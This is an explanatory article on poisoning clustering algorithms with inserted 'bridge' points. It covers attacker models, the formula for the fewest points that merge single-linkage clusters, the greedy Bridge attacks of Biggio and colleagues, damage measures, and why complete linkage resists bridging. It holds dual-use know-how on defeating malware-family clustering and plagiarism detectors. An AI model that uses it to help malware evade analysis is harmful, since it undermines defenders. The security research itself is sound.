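# Bridge-point poisoning of hierarchical, k-means and spectral clustering

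## Clustering algorithms and what a poisoner can change

Clustering sorts data points into groups so that the points in one group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The algorithm gets no labels, so it works only from the similarities between points. People use clustering to segment markets, sort web pages and group malicious programs into families. Poisoning means adding or altering input points so that the grouping of the remaining data gets worse. A bridge point is an attack point that lies between two clusters and causes the algorithm to join them.

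Malware analysts cluster data that strangers supply. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) note that analysts often collect samples from services such as VirusTotal or with honeypots, machines that deliberately expose known weaknesses so that malware will infect them. Anyone can submit a program to VirusTotal or a similar service, Anubis, according to *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014). If analysts later cluster those submissions, a malware author who sent some in controls a small percentage of the input.

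Clustering works on numbers, so the 2013 malware experiment represented each program as a point with six coordinates, all taken from its web traffic: the number of requests to fetch data, the number of requests to send data, and the average address length, number of parameters, amount of data sent and reply length. Programs with similar traffic are grouped into one cluster, and analysts write a detection signature for that cluster. Biggio and colleagues expect wrong clusters to lead to lower detection rates or more false alarms, and to make it harder to find the right removal tool after an infection.

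Poisoning of clustering has received limited attention, according to *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024). *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reports that most poisoning studies of models that learn from unlabelled data still measure the harm to a later classification or detection task and do not examine the clusters themselves. A literature review in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) found that experiments had shown most unsupervised models to be vulnerable to some form of poisoning, but this finding does not specify how many points an attacker needs or what the attacker has to know.

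### How the algorithms form groups

Hierarchical clustering starts with every point in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the closest clusters until one remains. Single linkage takes the distance between two clusters to be that of their closest pair of points. Complete linkage takes that of their farthest pair. Martínez-Pérez (2013), in *Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods*, writes this for clusters B and B′ as

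single linkage: ℓ(B, B′) = min d(x, x′)

complete linkage: ℓ(B, B′) = max d(x, x′)

where x runs over B and x′ over B′. The successive merges form a tree, the dendrogram, and the height of each join in the tree is the distance at which the merge happened. To get actual clusters, the analyst cuts the tree at some height, the cutoff, and ignores every merge above it.

For four points on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 6, single and complete linkage both merge 0 with 1 at height 1, then 4 with 6 at height 2. Single linkage joins the two pairs at height 3, the distance from 1 to 4. Complete linkage joins them at height 6, the distance from 0 to 6. A cutoff of 3.5 therefore gives one cluster under single linkage and two under complete linkage.

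Equivalently, single linkage with cutoff t puts two points in the same cluster exactly when a chain of points connects them with no step longer than t. Most attacks on single linkage rely on this description. The ends of the chain may be very far apart. Complete linkage rules this out, because all the points of a cluster must lie within t of each other.

K-means works differently. The analyst fixes the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for K centres c₁, …, c_K that make the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre small:

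Q = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

K-means starts from some initial centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With the same four points (0, 1, 4 and 6), K = 2 and starting centres at 0 and 1, the first assignment puts 0 alone and groups 1, 4 and 6. The centres move to 0 and 3.67. The point at 1 is now closer to the centre at 0, so it joins that cluster, the centres move to 0.5 and 5, and the procedure stops. Von Luxburg (2010) notes in *Clustering stability* that k-means generally stops at a local optimum, a solution that these two steps cannot improve even though a better one may exist. The result therefore depends on the starting centres.

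Spectral clustering turns the data into a graph. Each point becomes a node, and an edge between two nodes has a weight that grows with their similarity, for instance exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²). *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the aim as dividing the graph so that edges between groups have low weight and edges within groups have high weight. The cut is the total weight of the edges between a group S and the rest, Sᶜ. Minimising the cut alone does not work, because an empty group has a cut of zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) therefore divides the cut by the volume of each side, which is the total weight of the edges at its nodes: Ncut(S) = cut(S)/vol(S) + cut(Sᶜ)/vol(Sᶜ). In practice the algorithm forms the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the edge weights and the diagonal matrix D holds their row sums. It computes the eigenvectors for the K smallest eigenvalues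 of L, or of a normalised version of L, uses them as new coordinates for the points and runs k-means on those coordinates.

Density-based clustering groups points in dense regions. In DBSCAN, the standard example, a core point is one with at least minPts points, itself included, within a radius ε. Core points within ε of each other go in the same cluster. A non-core point within ε of a core point is a border point, and any other point is noise and belongs to no cluster. A later method, HDBSCAN*, builds a hierarchy and picks suitable radii for different parts of the data. Villani and colleagues observe that HDBSCAN* behaves like single linkage when minPts = 1. Every point is then a core point, so the density requirement has no effect.

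### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Most later work uses or adapts the attacker model that Biggio and colleagues set out in 2013. To apply it, an analyst specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then derives an attack strategy from them.

An attacker may aim to violate availability, integrity or privacy. An attack on availability aims to make the clustering as bad as possible. An attack on integrity aims to change where certain samples end up while leaving the rest of the clustering roughly as it was. An attack on privacy tries to learn about the system's users by working backwards from the clusters. The 2013 and 2014 papers mention privacy attacks but don't test any. In the model, attacks are also either targeted, which means they concern particular samples, or indiscriminate, which means they may affect any sample.

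An attacker's knowledge has four parts: the data, how the system turns samples into features, the algorithm, and the algorithm's parameters. An attacker who has all four has perfect knowledge. One who lacks the data may still gather a substitute set from the same source by running a honeypot. Later papers assume less than perfect knowledge. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) lets the attacker run the target algorithm as a service without knowing what it is. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) also hides the algorithm and gives the attacker only an inexact version of the distance measure. In the basic version of both attacks, the attacker still sees the whole data set, so "black-box" is less restrictive here than it may sound.

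Capability covers how many points the attacker controls and how far each may move. Clustering has no separate test phase, so the attacker has to tamper with the data to be clustered, whereas someone attacking a classifier can sometimes wait until training is over and then craft a deceptive input. Biggio and colleagues allow at most m new points and keep their features within a fixed range, such as the smallest box around the existing data. Defenders who use trimming, which leaves out a fixed share of the worst-fitting points, also have to guess how many bad points there are. Real samples limit the attacker further. For example, a malicious program must still run after the attacker has changed it.

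The strategy is then a constrained maximisation:

maximise E_{θ∼μ}[g(A′; θ)] subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A)

Here A is the attacker's initial set of samples, A′ is that set after manipulation, and Ω(A) is the set of all manipulations the attacker can make. The symbol θ stands for the facts about the system (its data, algorithm and settings), μ for the attacker's beliefs about those facts, and g for how well the attack achieves its goal. The attacker picks the manipulation with the highest average g over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ. An attacker with perfect knowledge already knows θ, so no averaging is needed.

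Researchers usually cannot solve this problem exactly. The output of hierarchical clustering does not follow a differentiable formula, and k-means depends on its starting centres, so its response to a changed point is hard to predict. Researchers use heuristics and random search instead. Perfect knowledge makes the simulated attacker stronger than most real ones, but a heuristic may miss the most damaging set of points, so a clustering that survives the test could still fail under another attack of the same size.

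### Poisoning, obfuscation and the choice of points

Biggio and colleagues call an attack poisoning when it targets availability and obfuscation when it targets integrity. Let C be the clustering of the original data D, and let f_D(D ∪ A′) be the clustering after the points A′ are added, restricted to the original points. The poisoner maximises the distance between C and f_D(D ∪ A′). In obfuscation, the attacker has certain samples to hide, chooses a target clustering that places them in another cluster and leaves everything else unchanged, and minimises the distance from the resulting clustering to that target. No sample may move farther than d_max.

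Their obfuscation experiment used images of handwritten digits, with 330 each of 0, 1 and 6, and 100 images of 3 that the attacker wanted to hide among the 6s. The attack moved every 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, as far as the limit d_max allowed. With d_max at about 3 to 4 (Euclidean distance between images), single linkage produced the three clusters the attacker wanted, and the altered digits still looked much like 3s. Beyond 4, the attack got worse and some of the 3s separated again. At intermediate distances, some of the altered images had linked the remaining 3s to the 6s, and moving them closer to the 6s broke the link.

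Attacks also differ in whether they insert new points or alter existing ones. The poisoning attacks of 2013 and 2014 insert new points. Cinà and colleagues add noise to a chosen subset of the existing points, with a limit on the change to any single feature, and Villani and colleagues do much the same. Chhabra and colleagues alter a single point and look for spill-over samples, which are untouched points that change cluster as a result. Insertion suits attacks on a service that accepts public submissions, while alteration suits an attacker whose own product is already in the data. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to detect plagiarism. The author of a plagiarised app can modify it and perhaps move other apps into the wrong cluster.

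This difference also affects how damage is measured. After an insertion, researchers can score the attack on the original points alone, so any change they find is damage to data the attacker never touched. Cinà and colleagues and Villani and colleagues use scores that compare the clusterings of all points, including the altered ones. Such a score may drop partly because altered points changed cluster when their own features changed. Counting spill-over samples avoids this problem.

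### Measuring the damage

The distance between clusterings in the 2013 and 2014 papers starts from a table Y with one row for each point and one column for each cluster. An entry is 1 if the point belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives a square matrix YYᵀ with a 1 wherever two points share a cluster. If Y′ is the table after the attack, the clustering distance is

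d_c = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both tables contain the original points only. Biggio and colleagues leave the poison points out because the attacker wants to spoil the grouping of the clean data, and the poison's own placement would bias the score.

Suppose that four points a, b, c and d form the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}, and that an attack changes them to {a, b, c} and {d}. The two matrices are:

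```
      before          after
     a b c d         a b c d
a    1 1 0 0         1 1 1 0
b    1 1 0 0         1 1 1 0
c    0 0 1 1         1 1 1 0
d    0 0 1 1         0 0 0 1
```

The two matrices differ in six entries. The pairs (a, c) and (b, c) are now together, the pair (c, d) is now apart, and each pair appears twice, once in each order. Each difference is 1 or −1, so the squares sum to d_c² = 6 and d_c ≈ 2.45. The squared distance is the number of ordered pairs whose grouping changed, and half of it is the number of unordered pairs.

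The papers loosely describe d_c as the number of changed pairs. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues read a value of 250, on 329 malware samples, as 250 changed pairs. If they plotted the distance as they define it, 250 corresponds to 62,500 ordered pairs, or 31,250 distinct pairs. That would be about 58 percent of the 53,956 pairs that 329 samples can form, and the damage would be much greater than they described.

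For hierarchical methods, d_c also depends on where one cuts the dendrogram. The 2013 experiments use the cut that brings the poisoned result closest to the clean one. A real system could not select this cut because it does not have the clean result, and any other cut would give the same d_c or a higher one.

Biggio and colleagues report two further measures, because a single number doesn't show whether clusters merged or split. Split is the largest number of final clusters that contain points from any one original cluster, and Merge is the largest number of original clusters with points in any one final cluster. Both are crude in that a single stray point counts as much as half a cluster.

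Other papers prefer scores that correct for chance. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, which for n points equals 1 − d_c²/(n(n − 1)). Two unrelated clusterings will agree on many pairs by luck. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement that one would expect at random and rescales the rest, so that 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes the same kind of correction to a different quantity, the mutual information MI, which measures how much a point's cluster in one grouping reveals about its cluster in the other:

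AMI(U, V) = (MI(U, V) − E[MI(U, V)]) / (max{H(U), H(V)} − E[MI(U, V)])

H is the entropy of a clustering, which measures how evenly it spreads the points over its clusters, and E[MI] is the mutual information expected by chance. The table shows all these measures for the four points, starting each time from {a, b} and {c, d}.

| After the attack | d_c² | d_c | Split | Merge | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
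| {a, b, c, d} | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b, c}, {d} | 6 | 2.45 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 8 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Total merger and total fragmentation both score 0 on the adjusted measures, but their Split and Merge scores differ. A clean merger and a complete reshuffle have the same d_c. Such ties are likely with only four points, but the measures also capture different things on large data sets.

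The choice of measure may matter less to an attacker searching for effective points. Cinà and colleagues ran their attack on images of boots and shirts, trying to worsen ARI, AMI and d_c in turn, and saw no substantial difference. AMI can understate the damage when DBSCAN moves two points from the same cluster into noise, because their shared "noise" label makes them count as still together. Villani and colleagues prevent this by giving each noise point its own label.

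### Why stability under random noise does not settle the matter

Statisticians studied how sensitive clustering is to changes in the data long before anyone worried about attackers. Von Luxburg's 2010 overview describes their usual procedure, which is to make many slightly different versions of a data set by drawing random subsamples or adding random noise, cluster each version, and average the distances between the results. A low average means the clustering is stable. Statisticians mainly use this procedure to choose the number of clusters.

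An attacker who knows the data can choose a disturbance that random sampling would rarely produce. If one random disturbance in a thousand merges two clusters, it barely affects the average over all disturbances, but the attacker can supply exactly that one. In the 2013 malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues added randomly placed points, up to 5 percent of the data. Each new point formed its own cluster, and the grouping of the existing samples did not change. The same number of deliberately placed points broke clusters apart. Biggio and colleagues do accept a stable clustering as secure against untargeted disturbances such as Gaussian noise.

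Other guarantees hold for every small disturbance, not just on average. Martínez-Pérez quotes one for single linkage, due to Carlsson and Mémoli. It uses the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which measures how much the patterns of distances within two sets of points differ, even if the sets contain different numbers of points. The distance between two data sets' single-linkage trees, read as sets of merge heights, is never larger than the distance between the data sets themselves. This protects a defender against small changes. If two tight clusters have a gap of 10 between them and every point moves by at most 0.1, the gap changes by at most 0.2. The clusters then merge at a height between 9.8 and 10.2, so a cutoff of 6 still keeps them apart.

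Suppose an attacker leaves every point where it is and adds one more, halfway across the gap. Single linkage now merges the two clusters at height 5, so the same cutoff returns a single cluster. The theorem still holds, because the new point lies 5 away from its nearest neighbours. Even though the attacker added only one point, the enlarged data set is not close to the original in the sense that the theorem requires.

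## How a bridge point merges single-linkage clusters

If the cutoff in that example were 4 instead of 6, one point in the middle would leave two steps of 5, and the clusters would stay apart. Two evenly spaced points would merge the clusters, since each of the three steps would be about 3.33.

### The gap formula

Let h be the cutoff, and let g be the gap between clusters A and B, measured between their closest points, a in A and b in B. The clusters are separate, so g is larger than h. A bridge is a set of added points p₁, …, pₘ such that no step in the chain a, p₁, …, pₘ, b is longer than h. If the attacker spaces m points evenly along the line from a to b, they divide the gap into m + 1 steps of length g/(m + 1). Each step must be at most h, so m + 1 must be at least g/h. The smallest m that satisfies this is

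m = ⌈g/h⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With g = 1.0 and h = 0.3, g/h is 3.33, which rounds up to 4, so the attacker needs three points. They leave steps of 0.25. Two points would leave steps of 0.33, slightly too long, and single linkage would put each of the two in a cluster of its own.

No other placement works with fewer points. The steps of any chain from a to b add up to at least g, so if there are fewer than m points in between, at least one step is longer than h. The attacker has some room for error. In the three-point bridge, any one point can slide 0.05 along the line or about 0.17 sideways before one of its steps exceeds 0.3. Every point on the line from a to b lies inside the smallest box around the data, so the box that Biggio and colleagues impose on feature values never rules out a bridge. But features that can only be 0 or 1 have no halfway value, and the attack on Malheur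 had to work around this.

The formula doesn't contain the number of points in A or B. If each cluster has 50 points, three added points put 50 × 50 = 2,500 previously separate pairs in the same cluster. If each has 5,000 points, the same three do this to 25 million pairs. The attacker's share of the data falls from 2.9 percent to 0.03 percent, so a limit on the percentage of poison gives little protection to a large data set. Size can still matter indirectly, because a larger sample from the same two populations usually includes more points near the edges of each group, which narrows the gap and reduces the number of bridge points needed.

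Clean points can also form part of a bridge. Suppose clusters A and B are 1.2 apart and a third cluster, C, lies 0.5 from each of them. With h = 0.3, a direct bridge from A to B takes three points. The attacker can instead merge all three clusters with two points, placing one between A and C and the other between C and B.

### Chaining and the minimum spanning tree

Single linkage merges separate groups when a few intermediate points lie between them. Statisticians have long known about this effect, which they call chaining. It happens in clean data too, for example when a few unusual measurements fall between two groups. In a bridge attack, someone deliberately places points between the groups to cause it.

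Chaining is also useful because it lets single linkage follow a long, curved cluster whose ends are far apart, as long as every point has a close neighbour. A line of attack points can meet the same condition, so single linkage cannot distinguish it from a thin genuine cluster.

A minimum spanning tree shows where a bridge point could merge clusters in a data set. It connects all n points using n − 1 edges with the smallest possible total length. Deleting every edge longer than h leaves the single-linkage clusters at cutoff h. To see why, suppose a chain of steps no longer than h connects two points, but the tree's path between them contains a longer edge. Deleting that edge would split the tree in two, and some step of the chain would connect the two parts. Replacing the deleted edge with that step would give a shorter tree, which is impossible because the original tree was already the shortest.

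Each edge of the minimum spanning tree corresponds to one merge in the dendrogram, at a height equal to the edge's length. Cutting the dendrogram into k clusters deletes the k − 1 longest edges. An attacker who wants to merge everything can bridge each deleted edge. Bridging an edge of length gᵢ so that no gap is longer than h takes ⌈gᵢ/h⌉ − 1 points.

Bridging edge by edge is simple but sometimes uses more points than necessary. For example, suppose three tight clusters sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1, and the cutoff is 0.6. The minimum spanning tree has two edges of length 1, and each needs one bridge point. But a single point at the centre is 0.58 from every corner and merges all three clusters.

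### Where the idea came from

The first work on attacking cluster analysis concerned surveillance. Dutrisac's 2007 master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, divided surveillance into collecting information, analysing it and acting on the result. He argued that people trying to evade or test surveillance had concentrated on collection and action and neglected analysis. He developed attacks on classification, cluster analysis and association rules, which describe items that tend to occur together.

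Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, looked at the records of people who want to conceal what they do. Such records tend to be unusual because the activity is illicit, but only slightly, because the people try to look normal. Dutrisac and Skillicorn therefore expect these records to form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, which many common algorithms cannot detect. They report that adding a few carefully chosen records easily subverts even the more sophisticated algorithms. Skillicorn (2009), in *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, argued that data analysis in such settings must keep adapting because both normal behaviour and the adversaries change.

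Biggio and colleagues credit this work with the first attacks on clustering. They say it contains two separate ideas, fringe clusters and adding points between two clusters to merge them, which they trace to a notion of "bridging".

A fringe cluster consists of records that the attacker wants to hide near the border of one normal cluster. The attack succeeds if the analyst takes them for part of that cluster. An attacker uses a bridge to merge two clusters of other people's records, and the bridge records need no other purpose. The clustering distance d_c from the previous section separates the two cases because it counts only original points. If single linkage absorbs a fringe cluster into its neighbour and changes nothing else, d_c is 0. If a bridge merges two clusters of 50 original points each, d_c² is 5,000 and d_c is about 71.

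An attacker can also combine the two, as happened with some of the altered 3s in the obfuscation experiment. Biggio and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a cleverer attacker could alter just a few of the 3s and place them as bridges to the 6s.

### The greedy attack of 2013

An attacker who can add twenty points must decide where to put them all. One option is simulated annealing, a random search that changes the points slightly, reruns the clustering and keeps the best set it finds. Biggio and colleagues judged that this would take too many runs, so they added points one at a time, each in the most damaging position.

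To see which positions do most damage, they took 100 points in four clusters and mapped how much d_c rose for every possible position of one added point. The highest value lay between clusters that were close enough for a single point to join them. They therefore restricted the search to the links that separate the current clusters. The attack runs as follows:

1. Run single linkage on the current data, including any attack points already added, and cut the dendrogram into k clusters.
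2. Find the k − 1 links that the cut removed. These are the deleted edges of the minimum spanning tree.
3. Place one candidate point on each link, between its two ends.
4. Score the candidates and add the one with the highest score.
5. Repeat until the attacker has no points left.

The paper places each candidate "in between" the two ends of a link. The midpoint is the obvious choice because it minimizes the longer of the two new steps. If one midpoint doesn't merge the clusters, it forms its own small cluster, and the two halves of the link become candidates in the next round.

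At a fixed cutoff, this repeated halving can use more points than the gap formula requires. With g = 1.0 and h = 0.22, four evenly spaced points are enough. Halving takes seven, because steps of 0.25 are still too long and the next halving reduces them to 0.125. In the worst case, halving needs almost twice as many points as even spacing.

#### Three ways to score the candidates

Bridge (Best) tests each candidate by adding it to the data, rerunning the clustering, measuring d_c and removing it. The score is exact for that one point, but the attacker has to run the clustering k − 1 times to choose each attack point.

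Bridge (Hard) skips these runs. It assumes that a candidate will merge the two clusters at the ends of its link, updates the membership table to match and calculates d_c from it. When the current clusters are still the original ones, merging clusters of sizes s and t gives d_c² = 2st, so Hard picks the link with the largest product of the two sizes, without checking whether one point can close the gap.

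Bridge (Soft) makes the same assumption about the merger but replaces the ones and zeros in the table with probabilities. It estimates how likely each point is to belong to each cluster from the distances between points. For a point xᵢ and a cluster cₖ, the method starts with a kernel density estimate, which adds up contributions from all the points in the cluster and gives nearby points more weight:

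p(xᵢ | cₖ) = (1/|cₖ|) Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/w)

The sum runs over the points xⱼ in cₖ, |cₖ| is the number of points in the cluster, and w is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method then multiplies this by the cluster's share of the data, |cₖ|/n, and rescales the results so that each point's probabilities add up to 1. The cluster size cancels, which leaves

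y′ᵢₖ = (total weight of the points in cₖ) / (total weight of all points)

with every weight measured from xᵢ. A point deep inside a large, isolated cluster has nearly all its probability there. A point near the border of two clusters has some in each.

When w is very small, only the point itself and any exact duplicates carry weight, and the table returns to ones and zeros. When w is very large, all points carry the same weight, and every row shows each cluster's share of the data. The paper reverses these two limits, which would be correct if w multiplied the squared distance instead of dividing it.

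Biggio and colleagues avoided both extremes by setting w to the average distance between pairs of points, which was about 2 for their artificial data and about 0.2 for the malware. Two points at the average distance then have a weight of exp(−w) to each other, or about 0.14 in the artificial data and 0.82 in the malware data. Distance therefore had much less influence on the malware estimates, and cluster size had more.

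#### Cost

Hard and Soft run the clustering only once after each added point, to get the new dendrogram. How many more runs Best needs depends on the number of clusters. In the malware experiment, the attacker added up to 25 points to 475 samples. The clean data had about nine clusters, and the algorithm could choose up to 50 as the attack went on. If the number had stayed at nine, Best would have needed 25 × 8 = 200 extra runs. At 50 clusters throughout, it would have needed 1,225. That is manageable for a few hundred samples, where one run compares about 113,000 pairs. With 100,000 samples, one run compares about five billion pairs, and an attacker would have good reason to prefer Hard or Soft.

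#### Why Soft may choose a link that one point cannot close

According to Biggio and colleagues, Soft sometimes selects a bridge that will connect large clusters after several more points over one that can connect smaller, closer clusters immediately. In an invented example, clusters A and B have 50 points each, and C has four. All three are tight clumps on a line, with C at −0.5, A at 0 and B at 1. The cutoff stays at 0.3, so one point can join A to C, while joining A to B takes three. The bandwidth is the average distance between pairs, 0.54. The table shows the d_c that each method assigns to each candidate. The last three rows show the values after the attacker has placed a first point, p, halfway between A and B.

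| Candidate point | Best | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point, between A and C | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| First point, between A and B | 0 | 71 | 72 |
| Second point, between A and C | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| Second point, between A and p | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Second point, between p and B | 0 | 0 | 29 |

A point between A and B gives no immediate gain, so Best joins the tiny cluster C to A and never begins the long bridge. Hard begins the long bridge because its estimate treats the first point as merging two clusters of 50. When the point fails to merge them, Hard does not continue the bridge. Merging A with p would add no original points to A, so Hard estimates the damage as 0 and targets C instead.

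Soft also begins with the long bridge, but its second-round scores are almost equal. Most of the 29 comes from the blurred probabilities, which already differ from the original 0s and 1s before any clusters merge. Small differences in score therefore decide which point Soft adds next, and it may well continue the bridge. Two more points would complete the bridge and raise the true d_c from 0 to 71.

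This example shows that Soft can be less greedy than the other two methods, though partly because it is imprecise. In the real experiments, the cutoff changed after every added point, so the attack may not have followed this sequence. But Soft was the most damaging of the three on the malware data as the attacker's share approached 5 percent.

### When the attacker has to guess the cutoff

All of this assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues left attackers with limited knowledge to future work and proposed their results as a worst-case benchmark for measuring them.

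Suppose the attacker knows the data but not h. A bridge of m evenly spaced points works for every cutoff of at least g/(m + 1). For a gap of 1.0, the number of points needed rises quickly as the cutoff falls:

| Cutoff h | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |

A cautious attacker who is unsure of the cutoff will guess low. If the cutoff is really 0.3, an attacker who assumes 0.1 adds six more points than necessary but still merges the clusters, while one who assumes 0.5 merges nothing and leaves a stray point that an analyst might notice.

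If A and B are each a single cluster at the real cutoff h, then h is at least s, the length of the longest tree edge inside either of them. The attacker therefore only has to make the bridge as dense as the sparsest part of the clusters, with steps no longer than s, to merge them whatever the exact cutoff. This takes at most ⌈g/s⌉ − 1 points, so with g = 1.0 and s = 0.2, four points are always enough.

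A defender can force the attacker to add more bridge points by lowering h, but once h falls below s, one of the genuine clusters splits. Crussell and Kegelmeyer found a similar trade-off in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, where they attacked AnDarwin, an Android plagiarism detector that uses density-based clustering. They merged clusters by placing a series of crafted points, which they called "data mines", across the space between them. An analyst could change the clustering parameters to force the attacker to make more of these points, but the system then missed some plagiarised apps.

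The calculation changes if the analyst fixes the number of clusters instead of the cutoff. With K = 2, single linkage deletes the longest edge of the tree, whatever its length. With g = 1.0 and s = 0.2 as before, three attack points leave four edges of 0.25 in the gap. These are still the longest edges in the tree, so the algorithm deletes one of them and keeps A and B apart. Five attack points leave edges of 0.17. The longest edge is now the one of 0.2 inside A or B, so the algorithm deletes that edge, which splits one of the original clusters and leaves A and B joined.

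An attacker who doesn't have the data must also estimate where the clusters end. A substitute data set from the same source may give roughly the right gap, but the first and last points of the bridge must be within h of real members of A and B. The attacker can allow for errors in the estimate by extending the bridge slightly into each cluster, which takes a few more points.

### Why the same bridge fails against complete linkage

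Biggio and colleagues partly attribute single linkage's weakness to its closest-pair rule. Complete linkage instead measures the distance between two clusters, A and B, by their farthest pair of points. If a new point p between the clusters joins A, the distance becomes the larger of the old distance and the distance from p to the farthest point of B, so it cannot shrink.

A stronger result holds for complete linkage at a fixed cutoff h. If it separates A and B before the attack, it will never put all of A and all of B in one cluster, however many points the attacker adds. Some point of A must be more than h from some point of B, because otherwise A and B would have merged. Added points don't change that distance, and complete linkage cannot put two points more than h apart in the same cluster.

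The attacker can still rearrange parts of the clusters. Take four points on a line at 0, 2, 4.2 and 6.8, with a cutoff of 3. Complete linkage first merges 0 with 2 at height 2, then 4.2 with 6.8 at height 2.6. The next merge would be at height 6.8, which is above the cutoff, so the clusters are {0, 2} and {4.2, 6.8}.

A point added at 2.8 merges with 2 at height 0.8. Measured to the far end of this pair, 0 is 2.8 away and 4.2 is 2.2 away, so complete linkage merges 4.2 with the pair. Both 0 and 6.8 end up alone because their next merges would exceed the cutoff. The added point has split both original clusters and joined 2 and 4.2, which were in different clusters. Three of the six pairs of original points have changed, so d_c² is 6.

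The guarantee against complete mergers also depends on the fixed cutoff. If the analyst instead asks for two clusters, an attacker may be able to force all the original points into one of them without a bridge, by adding a distant point that takes the other. This is harder if attack points must stay within the range of the existing data.

Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) devised a separate attack for this algorithm in *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* and reported that it was effective on artificial data and in examples with malware and handwritten digits. At a fixed cutoff, such an attack can only break clusters up or regroup parts of them, as the point at 2.8 does. To merge two whole clusters, it would have to raise the cutoff that the analyst's method sets.

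## Why inserted points also split clusters

The effect of a bridge on single linkage depends on the rule that sets the cutoff. Suppose the analyst asks for two clusters from six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. Single linkage cuts the longest gap, which gives {0, 1, 2} and {5, 6, 8}.

An attacker inserts a point at 3.5, which splits the gap of 3 into two gaps of 1.5. The longest gap is now the one between 6 and 8. The algorithm still has to return two clusters, so it cuts there, and the original points end up in {0, 1, 2, 5, 6} and {8}.

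This single insertion merged two clusters and split one of them. Points 0, 1 and 2 now share a cluster with 5 and 6, which joins six pairs, and 8 is now separate from 5 and 6, which splits two pairs. Eight pairs have changed, or 16 ordered pairs, so d_c = 4. Split and Merge are both 2. The attacker put nothing near 8, which split off only because its link to 6 was the next longest in the data.

### Merging and splitting under different cut rules

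Adding a point can only lower the heights at which single linkage joins the original points. Every chain that connected two points before the insertion still connects them, and the new point may create a chain with shorter steps. At a fixed cutoff, an insertion can therefore merge clusters but never split them. With a cutoff of 2.5, inserting the point at 3.5 puts all six original points in one cluster.

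If the analyst instead fixes the number of clusters at K, merging two clusters leaves only K − 1, so single linkage cuts another link to get back to K. With K fixed, no algorithm can split a cluster without also merging parts of different clusters. If one of the original K clusters were split and no parts of different clusters merged, there would be at least K + 1 clusters, but the algorithm returns only K.

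Under the closest-cut rule of the 2013 experiments, the algorithm tried every number of clusters from two up to a ceiling and kept the one whose clustering had the lowest d_c from the clean result. In the six-point example, the best cut is at a height between 1 and 1.5. This leaves 3.5 in its own cluster and undoes the merger, but it also separates 8 from 5 and 6, so the inserted point now causes a split instead of a merger.

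| Cut rule | Original points after the insertion | d_c | Split | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 2.5 | {0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 8} | 4.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Two clusters | {0, 1, 2, 5, 6}, {8} | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Closest to the clean clustering | {0, 1, 2}, {5, 6}, {8} | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The closest-cut rule, which Biggio and colleagues used again in 2014, favours the defender and also affects the kind of damage seen in the experiments. It selects a lower cut to undo a merger whenever this corrects more pairs of points than it wrongly separates, and the lower cut breaks other links.

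Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method that returns a single grouping has all three of the properties he called scale invariance, richness and consistency. Scale invariance means that changing the units of distance does not change the clusters. Richness means that every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances. Consistency means that the clusters stay the same if distances within them shrink and distances between them grow. Every cut rule therefore lacks at least one of these properties.

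Single linkage with a fixed number of clusters lacks richness because it can only return groupings with that many clusters. The fixed number is also why a merger can force a split elsewhere. With a fixed distance cutoff instead, single linkage lacks scale invariance. Kleinberg also discusses a cutoff set at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, which lacks consistency. At a fraction of 0.3, the cutoff for the six points is 2.4. An attacker who adds a point at 12 raises the cutoff to 3.6, and the two clusters merge without a bridge.

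According to *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026), the properties no longer conflict if the analyst keeps the whole tree. But bridges can still distort that tree. The point at 3.5 lowers the height at which the two groups join from 3 to 1.5, wherever the analyst cuts. Someone writing a detection signature for a malware family also has to cut the tree at some stage, because they need a definite list of members.

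### Distant points and missing points

The distant-point attack on complete linkage also works on single linkage when the number of clusters is fixed. If the analyst asks for two clusters and the attacker adds a point at 12, the largest gap is between 8 and 12, a distance of 4. Single linkage splits the data there and leaves all six original points in one cluster.

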